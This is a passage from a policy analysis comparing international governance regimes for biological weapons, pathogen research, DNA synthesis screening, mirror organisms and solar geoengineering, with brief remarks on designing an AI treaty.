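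The adjustment procedure is therefore the part of this record that would help most with a fast-moving technology, but it would work only for changes that its founders can express as a new number on an existing list. A new way of making AI dangerous that used little computing power would need an amendment, as hydrofluorocarbons did. The voting rule would also be hard to copy. Weighting votes by computing power would reassure the United States and China, but would probably let either of them block a change.

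The findings on participation are harder to apply to AI. An inspector who examines an advanced AI system might learn how to build it, whereas one who measures a factory's emissions learns little of military value. Offering technical help can also expose secrets. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz reviews, found that for this reason, sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. The kind of assistance that attracts members to an environmental treaty might therefore be too sensitive to offer in an AI treaty.

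Governments may also have less warning than they expect. Hatz reports Toby Ord's argument that rival AI teams would probably stay close behind the leader, since Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb programme. Ord was arguing against leaving safety research until the last moment, but his reasoning also applies to building institutions. If several teams reach a dangerous capability within months of each other, negotiators may have to persuade more than one developer.

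To save time, governments could apply an agreement provisionally, as they did with GATT, and let an existing organization begin the inspections. They could also settle the procedure for adjusting limits before they agree on the first one, while nobody yet knows whom a tighter limit would hurt. These steps would not bring in a government that wanted no limits. In 1946 the Soviet Union was three years from its first bomb, and a quicker procedure would not have given it a reason to stop.

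## Biotechnology: do gaps between regimes matter more than overlap?

Governments banned germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and have since spread the control of biological dangers across arms control, health, trade and environmental bodies. These bodies sometimes hinder one another, most seriously over the sharing of virus samples. But the more dangerous failures involve work that no international body checks, such as secret weapons programmes, risky experiments and the sale of made-to-order DNA.

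### Who covers what

| Agreement or body | What it covers | Members | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force 1975 | Bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons | 189 states | Nobody; members can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | States must keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups | Binds all UN members | Nobody; a committee reviews national reports |
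| Australia Group (1985) | Shared lists of pathogens and equipment that need an export licence | 42 countries and the EU | Nobody; each government licenses its own exports |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | Detecting outbreaks and reporting them to the WHO | Almost every state | The WHO, if the state agrees |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines and drugs | Not yet open for signature | Nobody |
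| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Conservation, and states' rights over genetic resources | Almost every state except the United States | Nobody |
| Cartagena Protocol (2000) | Moving genetically modified organisms across borders | About 170 | Nobody; importing countries assess the risk |
| Nagoya Protocol (2010) | Consent and payment for the use of genetic resources | About 140 | National authorities only |

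The procedure for suspected cheating is the weakest part of this arrangement. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), members who suspect a breach can consult one another or ask the Security Council to investigate. Russia made the first request for a Security Council investigation in 2022, alleging that the United States was running weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. Few governments found the accusation credible, but even a well-founded accusation against a permanent member would face a veto.

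The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack without a Security Council vote, using experts whom governments nominate in advance. The team still needs the host country's permission to enter, and it can investigate only the use of a weapon, not its development. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of this mechanism, according to a statement carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026).

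BWC members have also agreed to report each year on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants, but nobody verifies the reports. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025), a network that follows the convention's meetings, counted 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, from about three-fifths of the members. Few laboratories undergo international safety inspections. The WHO regularly inspects the two that hold the world's remaining stocks of smallpox virus, one in Russia and one in Atlanta, but the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

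Catherine Rhodes, who also co-wrote the survey of global dangers, examined the international rules on biotechnology in an earlier book, *International Governance of Biotechnology* (2010). The rules covered subjects from arms control and disease to trade, the environment and illegal drugs. Governments had negotiated them separately, and Rhodes found them poorly coordinated as a response to one fast-moving science.

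Some of the overlap is useful, however. The WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health run a joint early-warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people. Rhodes and Kemp also note that the two health organizations have agreed to give technical support to the Secretary-General's investigations. They judge the breadth of coverage to be good and find the main weaknesses within particular areas. For example, a 2019 index they cite found no country fully prepared for an epidemic. Better coordination between international organizations would do little to help a country that has no money for laboratories.

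### An inspectorate for chemicals but not for germs

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no equivalent body. The OPCW figures below are from Rhodes and Kemp and date from about 2019. The BWC budget figure is from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
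|---|---|---|
| In force | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 193 | 189 |
| Staff | About 500 | 4 |
| Yearly budget | About €70 million | $1.4 million |
| Information from members | Compulsory declarations | Annual reports that many members do not file |
| Inspections | Routine visits to declared sites, and short-notice visits anywhere if a member demands one | None |
| If members disagree | Two-thirds can decide | Usually no decision |

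OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, finishing in the United States in 2023. The BWC had no inspectors to uncover the Soviet Union's secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people after the country joined the treaty. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

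From 1995, a group open to all BWC members negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the treaty. States would have declared their most relevant facilities, accepted some randomly chosen visits and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. A new organization would have run the system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Many delegations wanted to continue without American support, but the group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped.

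The technology explains part of the contrast. An army needs tonnes of a nerve agent, which is made from a small number of traceable ingredients. It can grow a biological weapon from a vial, in tanks that also make vaccines, and clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore less reassuring for biological weapons. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that inspectors would detect four in five chemical weapons programmes but only one in five biological ones. If they found nothing, the chance of cheating would fall to about 2 per cent for chemical weapons but only to about 8 per cent for biological ones.

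Inspectors can sometimes uncover a biological weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and that tonnes of it were missing. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspections took four years, even though the inspectors had powers that were imposed after a military defeat and that no government would grant in an ordinary treaty.

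Politics and timing also favoured the chemical treaty. Its negotiators finished in 1992, when the American and Russian governments both wanted to get rid of ageing stockpiles, and chemical companies had helped to test the inspection procedures. The American drug industry was much more hostile to visits under the biological protocol. Both treaties have a single worldwide forum, so the contrast shows how limited such a forum is when it has no inspectors and its members cannot outvote an objector.

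An inspectorate can also fail. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its forces later used sarin and chlorine. In 2018 a majority of OPCW members, over Russian opposition, gave the agency power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. After President Assad's fall in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that inspectors might need to visit more than 100 sites, several times the number Syria had declared. The inspectors could not stop the attacks, but they produced evidence, and a voting rule let members act on it.

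### The biological talks in late 2026

The United States itself helped revive the discussion. In 2021 it proposed a working group on measures that could include greater assurance of compliance, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, and the 2022 review conference created one covering seven subjects. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would increase the support unit from four staff to seven and set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review new science and one to help poorer members. Another group would study verification, including whether to create a dedicated organization.

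The BioWeapons Prevention Project reports an estimate that this first phase would cost two to three times the convention's current budget. That would still be small compared with the OPCW's budget, but many governments resist any increase in their payments to international bodies.

Progress under the BWC has depended on a few objectors. The Meeting of States Parties could not adopt a programme of work in December 2025, so it dealt only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and the BioWeapons Prevention Project notes that none explicitly supported Russia, whose position had caused the impasse.

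The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the August 2026 session. That figure overstates how close they were, because no paragraph binds any state until all of them accept the whole text. Russia and Iran had raised most of the objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording on legally binding verification and opposed letting donors outside the treaty, such as the EU, pay into a fund for poorer members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports good progress on the science mechanism but deep disagreement over export controls, because importing countries want a way to challenge refusals and exporting countries want to keep the final say.

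Consensus among 189 states is hard to reach even when nearly all are willing. If each state independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be about 15 per cent. Real governments bargain and follow one another, so the true odds may be better, but a single determined opponent still prevents consensus.

The August session also complicates the claim that a single institution makes participation easier for small states. The chair split the work among parallel groups, five of which met on the same day. Some delegations had only one person present and could not follow them all.

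The last session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science, no mechanism for cooperation and no means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). He urged them to agree on the report that week, in time for the 2027 review conference (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

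Even an agreement would not bring inspections soon, because under the 2025 draft the verification group would report to the following review conference, due in 2032. A few individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the BioWeapons Prevention Project's reports, suggests the Geneva Protocol, which could cover investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they need. A coalition of willing states could probably do this faster, but it could not give inspectors access to countries that stayed out.

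A central inspectorate is in principle the right remedy for secret weapons programmes, because no existing body has the right to enter a suspect laboratory, and closer links between existing bodies would not give them that right. The political conditions for an inspectorate do not exist yet. Until they do, governments could train more experts for the Secretary-General's investigations and fund the scientific review, neither of which requires a new treaty.

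### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The American government had funded both projects, but its security advisers reviewed the results only when the teams tried to publish them in *Science* and *Nature*.

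Three kinds of authority then became involved, each with a different concern:

- **Security review.** In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise.
- **Health cooperation.** Countries with infected poultry wanted to know which mutations to look for. In February 2012 a WHO meeting of 22 specialists, many of them influenza researchers, favoured full publication after a delay.
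- **Export control.** The Dutch government treated sending Fouchier's manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology, under EU rules based partly on the Australia Group's lists. Fouchier argued that the exemption for basic research applied, but sought a licence under protest.

One compromise was to publish shortened papers and send the full methods to health officials who needed them. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and export law made it harder to build one quickly. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government granted the licence in April, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

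The overlap caused a delay of about half a year and left unresolved whether Fouchier had needed the licence. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The greater failure was that nobody asked whether the research was too dangerous until the viruses were already in laboratory freezers, where an accident could release them whether or not a journal printed the methods.

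Closing that gap required someone to review the experiments before they began, so a world body with power over scientific publications would not have been enough. Funders and national regulators are best placed to conduct these reviews because they can withhold money or permission. The WHO could act as lead agency for a common standard, but its 2022 framework for responsible research and its members' 2024 resolution on laboratory safety are both voluntary. The United States has paused, allowed and again restricted public funding for such work. Rules tied to funding also don't cover private laboratories, so the standard would need the backing of national laws.

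### Who owns a virus sample?

Fouchier had started with a virus from Indonesia. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO's laboratory network after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. It cited its rights under the biodiversity convention, whereas health officials had treated samples as something countries shared freely for everyone's protection. The conflict resembled the older one over plant genes, except that a delay could now lead to deaths in an epidemic.

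WHO members settled the influenza part in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that use the virus-sharing network contribute money and promise some of their vaccines or other products. The framework does not cover seasonal flu or any other pathogen.

The Nagoya Protocol took effect in 2014. It lets a country require consent and an agreed contract before anyone uses its genetic resources, which many governments take to include pathogens. This works tolerably for a plant that a company may study for ten years, but badly for an outbreak. If 50 laboratories each wanted samples from 100 countries, they could need 5,000 separate contracts. With a common pool and a standard contract for each participant, 150 would be enough. The protocol requires members to consider health emergencies when they write their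 laws, but does not specify how fast they must act.

The protocol does contain a useful rule about overlap. Where states have agreed on a specialized system for sharing certain resources and their benefits, that system applies instead, as long as it is consistent with the protocol's aims. The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, was meant to supply such a system for dangerous pathogens in general. WHO members adopted the main text on 20 May 2025 but left the details of pathogen sharing to an annex. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO a fifth of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half of that free.

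Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and a seventh round of talks in July also ended without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, whether to exclude influenza, and which laboratories and databases would take part, according to Ramakrishnan's report for the advocacy group Third World Network (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

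Databases matter because a company may no longer need a physical sample to design a vaccine. Chinese researchers released the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and within days Moderna had designed a vaccine from the sequence alone. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, the country that provided it loses its leverage over the vaccine, but requiring users to register and accept a contract may delay scientists' access. Developing countries have reason to insist on keeping that leverage, since rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply in both 2009 and 2021.

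After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Governments aim to put the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Until the Assembly adopts it, no state can sign the Pandemic Agreement, which then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

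In this case overlap did cause the harm, and a lead agency is a better answer than a new central body. The WHO already runs the laboratory network, and the Nagoya rule lets it take over the governance of pathogens without dismantling the rest of the biodiversity regime. The remaining dispute is about who gets the vaccines, and merging the two regimes would only have moved that dispute into a single institution.

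### DNA by mail order

Many companies make DNA to order from sequences customers submit. A careful company compares each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checks who is buying. No treaty requires these checks. The BWC and Resolution 1540 oblige states to prevent the making of biological weapons, but neither mentions screening. The Australia Group's lists cover some DNA synthesis machines, but a licence to export a machine does not control what its owner makes with it.

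Several large suppliers have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members are usually said to hold about 80 per cent of the market. Their screening would not necessarily stop 80 per cent of attackers, because most customers are honest and an attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

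AI makes screening by comparison with known sequences less reliable. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed many of them. After the software's makers updated it, detection rose to about 97 per cent for the variants most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. At the BWC's August 2026 session, the chair pointed to reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, which a list of known dangers might not include.

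Efforts to require screening are mostly national. A 2024 American policy told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require suppliers in the EU to screen. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva foundation that opened in 2024, develops free screening tools and common standards but cannot make anyone use them.

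This is a weakest-link problem, but solving it does not require an inspectorate like the OPCW's. Governments could set the same minimum rule in national law and test suppliers with disguised orders, as Esvelt's group did. They would also need to centralize one kind of information, the records of orders, because a buyer can order a virus in pieces from several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless piece. Only someone with access to all the orders could recognize the virus. Companies would want strong protection for their customers' secrets before they joined.

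### Organisms that nobody has made yet

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognize molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to stop such a bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural checks. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and urged researchers not to build one.

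Existing treaties cover only part of the danger from mirror organisms. The BWC would ban one made as a weapon, but it permits peaceful research. The Cartagena Protocol would probably apply if someone shipped a living one across a border, but by then the organism would already exist. Neither treaty gives any body the authority to stop a laboratory from building one in its own country.

So far, scientists and funders have done most to fill the gap. They discussed limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. The main disagreement is over where to stop. Few people want to ban mirror proteins and other small mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but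 would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

A new central agency for mirror bacteria would have almost nothing to inspect at present. The science mechanism under negotiation at the BWC could track how close researchers are to creating them, while the few funders able to pay for the work could agree not to fund it and governments could write the limit into law. A ban would also be easier for governments to accept now than later, because no army or company has mirror bacteria to give up. Once companies have invested in mirror ribosomes, it will be harder to decide what the ban should cover.

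## Geoengineering: can any arrangement restrain a state able to act alone?

Nobody is cooling the planet on purpose yet, so governments could still restrict solar geoengineering before any country depends on it, as they could with mirror bacteria. But mirror bacteria would threaten every country, whereas some countries might gain from a cooler planet. A government that expected to gain could start without other countries' agreement, and the effects would reach them too.

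The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, about 20 kilometres up. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds to make them reflect more light. High-altitude particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered the Earth's average temperature by about 0.5 °C over the next year or two. Injected particles would also soon fall out of the stratosphere, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Carbon dioxide would still build up and acidify the oceans, and if the flights suddenly stopped, the warming they had offset would return quickly.

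Most of the evidence on other effects, such as changes in rainfall, comes from climate models. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* concludes that informed and globally coordinated use could ease many, but not all, effects of climate change.

### The free driver

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) cites an estimate that enough cooling to offset this century's projected warming might cost about $8 billion a year. Many governments could afford that. Because cooling is so cheap, the country that wants the most of it can decide for everyone. Weitzman calls this country the free driver, in contrast to the free-rider problem with cutting emissions, which is so expensive that each country is tempted to leave it to others.

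Suppose four countries, A, B, C and D, prefer 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 °C of cooling respectively, and cooling costs almost nothing. If A, B and C stop at 0.8 °C, D adds another 0.7 °C, which the others cannot reverse. The table shows each country's loss, calculated as the square of the difference between the actual cooling and its preferred amount.

| Country | Preferred cooling (°C) | Loss at 1.5 °C | Loss at 0.75 °C | Loss with no cooling |
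|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.69 | 0.3025 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| D | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5625 | 2.25 |
| Total | | 3.18 | 0.93 | 3.18 |

D's choice of 1.5 °C produces more than three times the total loss that the average, 0.75 °C, would produce. A complete ban, at 0 °C, produces the same total loss as D's choice because both are equally far from the average. D bears most of the loss under a ban, while A bears most of it when D decides.

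The example assumes that only temperature matters, that every country counts equally, and that nobody counteracts the cooling or punishes D for it. Adding a risk of unforeseen harm would make both 1.5 and 0.75 look worse and favour the ban, while adding a risk that warming triggers a disaster would do the opposite.

### Putting the thermostat to a vote

Weitzman's remedy is an assembly in which countries vote in proportion to their populations. Increasing the cooling would require three-quarters of the votes, but reducing it would require only one-quarter. An executive arm would carry out the decisions and penalize countries that disobeyed, and a judicial arm would settle disputes.

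Weitzman bases the threshold on a judgement about risk. He assumes that each degree of unwanted cooling does three times as much harm as each degree of missing cooling, and proves that a three-quarters rule then minimizes total loss. In general, if excess cooling accounts for a share λ of the combined harm per degree, the best threshold for an increase is also λ. He picked three-quarters somewhat arbitrarily and suggests two-thirds for the less cautious and four-fifths for the more cautious.

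If the four countries have equal populations, a two-thirds rule leads to 0.5 °C of cooling, because B, C and D have enough votes to reach that level and only C and D want more. Under a four-fifths rule, A can keep cooling at 0.2 °C. Under a three-quarters rule, B, C and D can raise it to 0.5 °C and A can vote it back down to 0.2 °C, and the total loss is the same at both levels. The proof assumes that losses rise linearly, at the same rates for every country. With squared losses, as in the table, the average of the countries' preferred levels is best, and no fixed threshold reliably produces it.

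Weitzman thinks countries might agree slightly more easily on cooling than on emissions, because they would not first have to divide up a large bill. But a country whose rains failed after the assembly voted for more cooling would probably demand compensation, which would revive the argument about money.

A more basic problem is getting states to join. Under the two-thirds rule, D gets one degree less cooling than it wants, but it could get the full amount by staying out. The penalties for disobedience would have to outweigh that extra degree, and D would have to agree to them in advance. Voting by population would also give the United States about 4 per cent of the votes, while India and China together would have about 35 per cent, enough to block any increase or force a cut. Weitzman admits he has no good answer to why states would join, and calls the proposal almost surely naive.

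### Small coalitions and countermeasures

A single small country probably could not keep cooling the planet for long if powerful countries objected. *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira, 2013) therefore considers groups of countries strong enough to act together. In climate models, the effects differ by region, so countries disagree about how much cooling is best. In the paper's "global thermostat setting game", coalition members want the smallest coalition that is still powerful enough to act, because each new member would shift the amount of cooling away from what they prefer.

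Suppose that B and C together can cool the planet and stop anyone else from doing so. They settle on 0.65 °C, and their combined loss is 0.045. Admitting D and moving to the new average of 0.93 °C would more than quadruple that loss, and admitting A instead would double it. B and C would therefore want to keep others out, whereas the usual difficulty in climate treaties is getting countries to join. A universal body would have to persuade the countries already able to act to share a decision they could make without it.

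Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, drop the assumption that nobody counteracts the cooling. A country might neutralize the particles or release gases that warm the planet, though neither technology exists yet. In their model, a country with preferred cooling Tᵢ that contributes gᵢ itself, when total cooling is T, has a loss of

½b(Tᵢ − T)² + ½cgᵢ²

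The first term is the harm from a temperature it dislikes, and the second is the cost of its own effort. The next table applies the formula to A and D alone, with b = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Outcome | Cooling (°C) | Loss to A | Loss to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D cools and A cannot respond | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| D cools and A warms | 0.81 | 2.04 | 2.62 |
| Both agree to do nothing | 0 | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| Both agree on a level and share the work | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

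If A cannot respond, D does best alone and will sign neither agreement. Heyen and colleagues find that without countermeasures a moratorium is never stable between two countries. If A can respond and the two reach no agreement, D produces 6.9 degrees of cooling and A produces 6.1 degrees of warming, for a net cooling of 0.81 degrees. These figures illustrate, rather than forecast, how two countries could spend enormous effort to reach roughly the temperature they might have agreed on. Both countries would then do better under either agreement than in this "climate clash", although A prefers the moratorium and D prefers joint cooling.

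The threat of retaliation can therefore make a treaty possible but does not guarantee one, and the outcome is still a clash if talks fail. A moratorium is not always an improvement either. In the table, its total loss is greater than when D acts alone, and Heyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cases where climate damage is severe. Trade sanctions could work similarly to countermeasures. Governments have shown that they can impose sanctions, but not that they would do so over the climate.

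### What existing rules cover

Rhodes and Kemp found almost no binding rules on solar geoengineering. The table shows the main instruments that touch on it.

| Instrument | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Modification Convention (1977) | Bans military or other hostile use of techniques that alter the environment and cause widespread, long-lasting or severe harm | Binding on nearly 80 states, including the United States, Russia, China and India |
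| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Protect the ozone layer, which sulphate particles could damage | Binding on every state, but sulphur is not on the list of controlled chemicals |
| Decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity (2010) | Asks states not to allow geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is adequate science and regulation, except small controlled studies | Not binding, and the United States is outside the convention |
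| Amendment to the London Protocol on dumping at sea (2013) | Would require permits for fertilizing the ocean, and could extend to other marine methods | Not in force; it needs ratification by two-thirds of the parties, and only a handful have ratified |

The 1977 convention followed American attempts to seed clouds in the Vietnam War to prolong the monsoon over enemy supply routes. It is the only one of the four that is both binding and directly about deliberate changes to the weather and climate, but it expressly exempts peaceful uses, so D could say that it was protecting its farmers. A state that suspected hostile intent could complain to the Security Council, where the accused state might have a veto.

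The parties to the biodiversity convention have reaffirmed their 2010 decision on geoengineering, which supporters often describe as a moratorium. The text only invites states to consider its guidance, so it is more useful as evidence of what most governments think than as a legal barrier. Every state belongs to the ozone regime, which has a respected scientific panel that already assesses stratospheric particles. But controlling sulphur under that regime would require an amendment, as controlling hydrofluorocarbons did, and any state could decline to ratify it.

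Governments have twice failed even to commission a study through the UN Environment Assembly, where the UN's members set the work of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked for an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and the sponsors withdrew the text. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert panel on the technology's "risks and opportunities". According to *Solar geoengineering international rules stalemate*, a group of African and Pacific island states, Mexico and Colombia rejected it as a veiled attempt to make solar geoengineering respectable. These countries wanted a ban instead, but that failed too.

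Mexico and several African states had co-sponsored the 2019 text. In five years the main resistance had shifted from a country able to deploy the technology to countries that feared others would. Either side could block a resolution because the Assembly normally works by consensus.

### Diplomacy and private money since 2025

In *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, Hassan and Thompson (2025) report that governments tabled no new resolution on solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), at the Assembly's next session in December 2025. They say discussion took place in corridors and side events. Their organization, DSG, had advised delegates to hold expert dialogues and train officials rather than negotiate, because political constraints were tight and many countries were unprepared.

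A UNEP working paper published in May 2026 found that solar geoengineering was not a viable response to climate change, but would still allow research as "a limited scientific inquiry" under globally coordinated oversight (UNEP 2026). UNEP did not have the authority to provide that oversight, and SRM360, an information service on solar geoengineering, points out that UNEP's working papers are preliminary documents meant to start discussion.

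The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision. The draft had acknowledged that warming would probably pass 1.5 °C within a few years, and advocates increasingly present solar geoengineering as a way to lower peak warming. A month earlier, the charity Renaissance Philanthropy had held a three-day summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, attended by more than 250 people. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is attracting attention but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

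Private companies have moved faster than diplomats. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons in quantities far too small to change the climate. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its flights. Stardust is more ambitious. By September 2026 it had raised $75 million to develop reflective particles (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*), and it wants governments as its customers.

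That business plan suggests that companies are more likely to equip a free driver than to be one. A government that bought a finished system would not need a long research programme of its own, so other countries might have less warning. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues more broadly that states and companies increasingly approach these technologies as a way to gain a strategic edge, while governance lags behind. Some of the firmest restrictions so far are local. In 2025, Florida made it a crime to release substances to alter the weather or sunlight, but a state law cannot bind other countries.

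### Ban it, govern it in pieces, or decide centrally

*Solar Geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) calls for an international non-use agreement. Frank Biermann had earlier proposed a world environment organization, but the paper argues that the present international system cannot control planetary cooling in an inclusive and just way. The website of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign lists five commitments. Governments would not fund development of the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, deploy it if others developed it, or support it in international institutions. The ban on patents would directly affect a company such as Stardust.

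Nicholson, Jinnah and Gillespie (2017), in *Solar radiation management*, propose polycentric governance, which is spread across several bodies and could begin immediately. They want to prevent uncontrolled development, allow useful research, involve the public and keep solar geoengineering subordinate to emission cuts. They propose three near-term measures that would not require a new treaty: a system for making research transparent, a global forum for public engagement, and government consideration of solar geoengineering in the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, a review of collective progress every five years.

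Weitzman's assembly is the most developed version of the third proposal, a central body with power to decide.

The proposals rest on different views of what research can achieve. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026), Gruener, of the research group Reflective, writes that nobody can yet say whether the world could use the technology responsibly, and sets out 45 research activities to find out. Supporters of non-use reply that no safe experiment could answer that question. In the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the ecologist Wolfgang Cramer argues that only full-scale deployment would reveal the effects on ecosystems, and by then people would be living with them. The legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors conclude that precaution in international law requires states not to develop the technology, but still allows ordinary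 climate and atmospheric research.

Cramer's point is strong for rainfall and ecosystems, where natural variation could hide the effect of any small test. It is weaker for narrower questions that a small release could help to answer, such as how particles clump together or react with ozone. The value of those answers depends on whether they would make deployment more likely, and nobody has good evidence on that.

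Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues also criticize a decade of prominent assessments for treating participation in research governance as a substitute for the power to decide. The same objection could apply to the global forum in the polycentric proposal, where a farmer in Mali could speak but still have no say over whether the flights began. Weitzman makes a similar complaint, although his solution is the opposite. He accepts the need for advisory commissions and transparency, but finds them "all too vague" without a rule for the final decision. Advocates of non-use would answer that his assembly has no way to make powerful states obey it, and his admission about membership supports them.

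Defenders of governed research think a ban would leave most countries ignorant and would not make the idea go away. An academic working group that included Nicholson, Jinnah and Gillespie wrote in a 2018 report, quoted in Carbon Brief's *World must act quickly to govern solar geoengineering, report says*, that the idea "can neither be wished away nor delegated to technicians". The group took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Aarti Gupta, Ken Conca and Prakash Kashwan also belonged to the group, according to the author list of Chhetri, Chong and colleagues (2018), *Governing Solar Radiation Management*, and all three later co-wrote the non-use proposal. People who had agreed that governments should act soon therefore later disagreed about whether governing research would restrain the technology or advance it.

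### Which would bind the states able to act?

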